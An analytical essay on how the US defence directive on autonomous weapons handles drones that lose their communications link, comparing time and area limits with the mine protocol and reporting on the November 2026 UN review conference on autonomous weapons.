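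The directive's rule does not require a link while the weapon stays within its limits, which the commander sets. The directive sets no maximum duration or area, so a commander who intends a six-hour search of a large area can satisfy the rule as easily as one who intends a two-minute attack on a single truck. Other law still applies in both cases.

Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon now refers to an "operator" instead of a "human operator". This changes little in practice, because the directive defines an operator as a person. The directive still lists degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of failure (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

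The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels covers only weapons under an operator's supervision, which an enemy could end by jamming the link. The definition depends on whether the weapon is designed to let operators intervene, so the exemption may still apply when jamming prevents them from doing so. Switching the weapon off whenever the link fails would remove the doubt, but the jamming that precedes an attack would then disable the vessel's defences.

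The department's principles for AI, which the directive applies to weapons, raise a similar problem. They require that people be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A command to do so works only if the weapon receives it. A weapon could instead deactivate itself, but its software would first have to detect the unintended behavior, and it is unclear from the directive whether self-deactivation would meet the requirement.

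### Testing under the directive

Weapons have to undergo verification, validation and realistic tests against adaptive opponents who use feasible countermeasures, which should include jamming. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour.

If engineers change a weapon after its initial operational tests, testers have to check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. They must identify any new states the system can operate in and test each one. Changes to how the weapon moves between states may require new tests of the whole system. Rewriting a lost-link procedure should count as such a change, since it alters what the weapon does when it loses its connection.

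The 2023 version also requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy software. Quick reprogramming helps them correct unintended behaviour before the next flight, but not in a weapon that is already flying out of contact.

Unlike the mine protocol, the directive gives no maximum failure rate. It requires the department to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It reasonably adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. But because officials don't publish the acceptable level, outsiders can't check compliance with it as they can with the one-in-a-thousand limit for mines. Officials can also ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review when a military need is urgent.

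The wording may soon change again. President Trump ordered an update in a June 2026 memo, and it must account for AI's growing capabilities, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). In July, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) that the definitions should be updated, not replaced.

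### Whether human control requires a link

The directive allows a weapon to continue without contact while it stays within its limits. A stricter argument would rule this out:

1. People control an attack only if someone can intervene until the moment of impact.
2. Intervening requires a link to the weapon.
3. A weapon out of contact has no link.

Therefore, nobody controls a weapon that is out of contact. The third premise is true by definition, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the other two premises.

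Controlling a weapon probably does not always require the power to intervene after launch. A gun crew cannot call back an artillery shell, yet most people would say that the crew controls its fire, because it chose the target and the shell arrives within a minute or so. But a cruise missile flying at 800 km/h needs an hour to reach a building 800 km away, and civilians may enter the building during that time. Without a link to the missile, the commander still controls where it strikes but has to rely on an hour-old judgment about who is there.

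Mines support the argument better. The people who lay a mine choose its location but not who sets it off, possibly weeks later. The rules of 1907 and 1996 treat this as a serious problem, but neither set requires that anyone be able to intervene up to the moment the mine explodes. They rely instead on warnings, human monitoring and time limits, which governments have accepted as ways to restrict a weapon that nobody can stop.

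The power to intervene is most important in a long search, because the commander may not know what the drone will attack, or when and where. Like a mine, a searching drone can attack a target that no person has chosen, but it can also travel to find one. With target lock, a person has already chosen the target and the attack usually ends within minutes.

Intervening usually, but not always, requires a two-way link with the weapon. Soldiers guarding a minefield can stop a civilian from walking into it without sending the mines any signal. A vehicle that can't reply may still be able to receive an order to stop, though whoever sends the order has to learn from another source that something is wrong. These alternatives seldom exist for a drone deep in enemy territory, so losing the link usually means losing the ability to intervene.

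If control means that a person can prevent a wrongful attack, it requires more than a working link. An operator who supervises ten drones, or who sees a moving truck two seconds late, may be unable to stop an attack in time.

The law of war contains a related but weaker duty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the attack can be expected to cause excessive harm to civilians. The article does not explicitly require attackers to keep a link to every weapon until impact. But it does require them to take all feasible precautions, and a commander who cut off contact when it would have been easy to keep would find it harder to show that they had done so.

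### Control through limits set beforehand

The main reply to the argument is that a commander can exercise control before launch by limiting what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads U.S. Special Operations Command, described a similar aim when he imagined AI choosing targets. According to the Associated Press, he said people would need confidence that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

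A time limit restricts how much area a drone can search. A drone flying at 100 km/h that searches a strip 1 km wide covers 100 square kilometres per hour if the strips don't overlap. The table compares a short and a long search, assuming there are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre and the software has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking each one for a target.

| | 30 minutes | 6 hours |
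|---|---|---|
| Area searched | 50 km² | 600 km² |
| Civilian vehicles seen | 100 | 1,200 |
| Chance of at least one false match | 10% | 70% |
| Farthest distance from the starting point | 50 km | 600 km |
| Total area within that distance | 7,850 km² | 1.1 million km² |

A search that lasts 12 times as long covers 12 times the area, but the attack could happen anywhere in an area 144 times as large. A time limit therefore needs a geographic boundary as well. Without one, the commander in the six-hour case has authorized an attack anywhere in a region about twice the size of France.

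A boundary alone isn't enough either, because it limits where the weapon can attack but does not keep the commander's information up to date. In a small zone of 50 square kilometres, the drone could pass over every point 12 times in six hours, and each pass might find vehicles that were not there when the commander approved the zone.

Limits also differ in what the weapon must measure. A time limit requires only an onboard clock, which keeps running under jamming. A geographic boundary depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position, which gets worse when an enemy jams satellite positioning. A restriction to one type of target, such as military trucks, depends on recognition software, which can mistake a van for a truck. Commanders should therefore rely most heavily on time limits when they expect to lose contact with a weapon. The mine protocol also uses time limits to protect civilians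 once nobody is guarding a minefield.

No single limit on time out of contact suits every mission. A six-hour search of open water far from shipping lanes may be less risky than ten minutes over a town. The limit should depend on how long the facts that justified the attack are likely to remain true, which is much longer for parked bombers than for a truck on a public road.

Even well-chosen limits let the commander control only the overall risk, not each individual attack. For example, they can't stop the weapon from attacking a crew that surrenders within the approved area and period.

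The argument about intervention fails as a general test because it implies that gun crews don't control their shells. A narrower version is much stronger. The longer a weapon searches, and the more civilians it passes, the less convincing it is to treat approval before launch as control over the attack. For long searches in populated areas, the weapon should regain contact and get a person's approval before it attacks, or return without attacking.

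### Positions on new rules

Some governments consider existing law adequate for weapons of this kind, according to Anews, while others want new, binding rules for autonomous weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Anews reports that the treaty would ban unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. The ICRC is concerned that users have difficulty predicting and limiting the effects of autonomous weapons. Its 2021 recommendations called for both limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and human supervision with the ability to intervene and deactivate. A weapon that searches while out of contact could meet the limits but would probably not meet the supervision requirement.

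Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, similarly wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. The first ban has a practical advantage because it would apply in the same way whether or not the link was working. The second would require governments to agree on how much control is enough after contact ends, which they dispute.

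The UN human rights office warned before the latest negotiations that unless governments prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain them. A treaty would not bind criminals directly, but it could make the weapons harder to buy if fewer countries produced them.

The United States opposed a commitment to binding rules, and its own plans help explain why. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 says that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide those guidelines. A Pentagon official said that the department's current AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

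Russia and Israel also opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, although Ukrainian forces use many drones with onboard guidance. A country that depends on target lock could consistently accept a protocol, because it could restrict long searches without banning attacks on targets an operator has already selected.

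Existing law is partly adequate. It already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, and a new treaty would not make recognition software more accurate. But a general duty to take precautions gives little guidance to an engineer deciding how long a drone may search after losing contact. The mine protocol shows that governments can agree on numerical limits for a similar problem, at least when they can measure compliance.

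### The November 2026 review conference

Before the conference, a group of governmental experts had agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, Anews reports. This makes a text easier to draft, but the group did not decide whether the instrument should be legally binding.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. The conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Diplomats told The News International that Russian objections to procedural rules forced organizers to cancel several formal meetings. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the talks.

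The conference ended early on November 21, after all-night negotiations. The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, but did not give it a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. She told reporters that a legally binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Human Rights Watch criticized the outcome as "pushing the can down the road". Both the praise and the criticism fit the text, because the parties agreed to write something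 without agreeing to be bound by it.

Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty during the conference, while news reports give figures from nearly 100 to more than 100. These figures don't show that support fell since October, when 163 countries backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. At least 35 of those countries are not parties to the convention, which has only 128 parties. Voting for a resolution in New York also commits a government to less than supporting a specific treaty mandate in Geneva.

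Treaty supporters could try the General Assembly instead, where no single country can block a vote. Stop Killer Robots suggested this before the conference. But Russia, the United States and Israel could stay out of a treaty negotiated there. Although the consensus rule in Geneva gives those countries a veto, an agreement they accepted there would be more likely to affect the weapons they build.

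A binding protocol under the convention would also take time to take effect. Governments adopted the mine protocol in May 1996, and it entered into force in December 1998, according to its entry in the United Nations treaty register, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. The register lists 106 parties to the protocol, fewer than the convention has. If governments adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028 and ratified it at the same pace, it would enter into force in mid-2031 and bind only the countries that had joined it.
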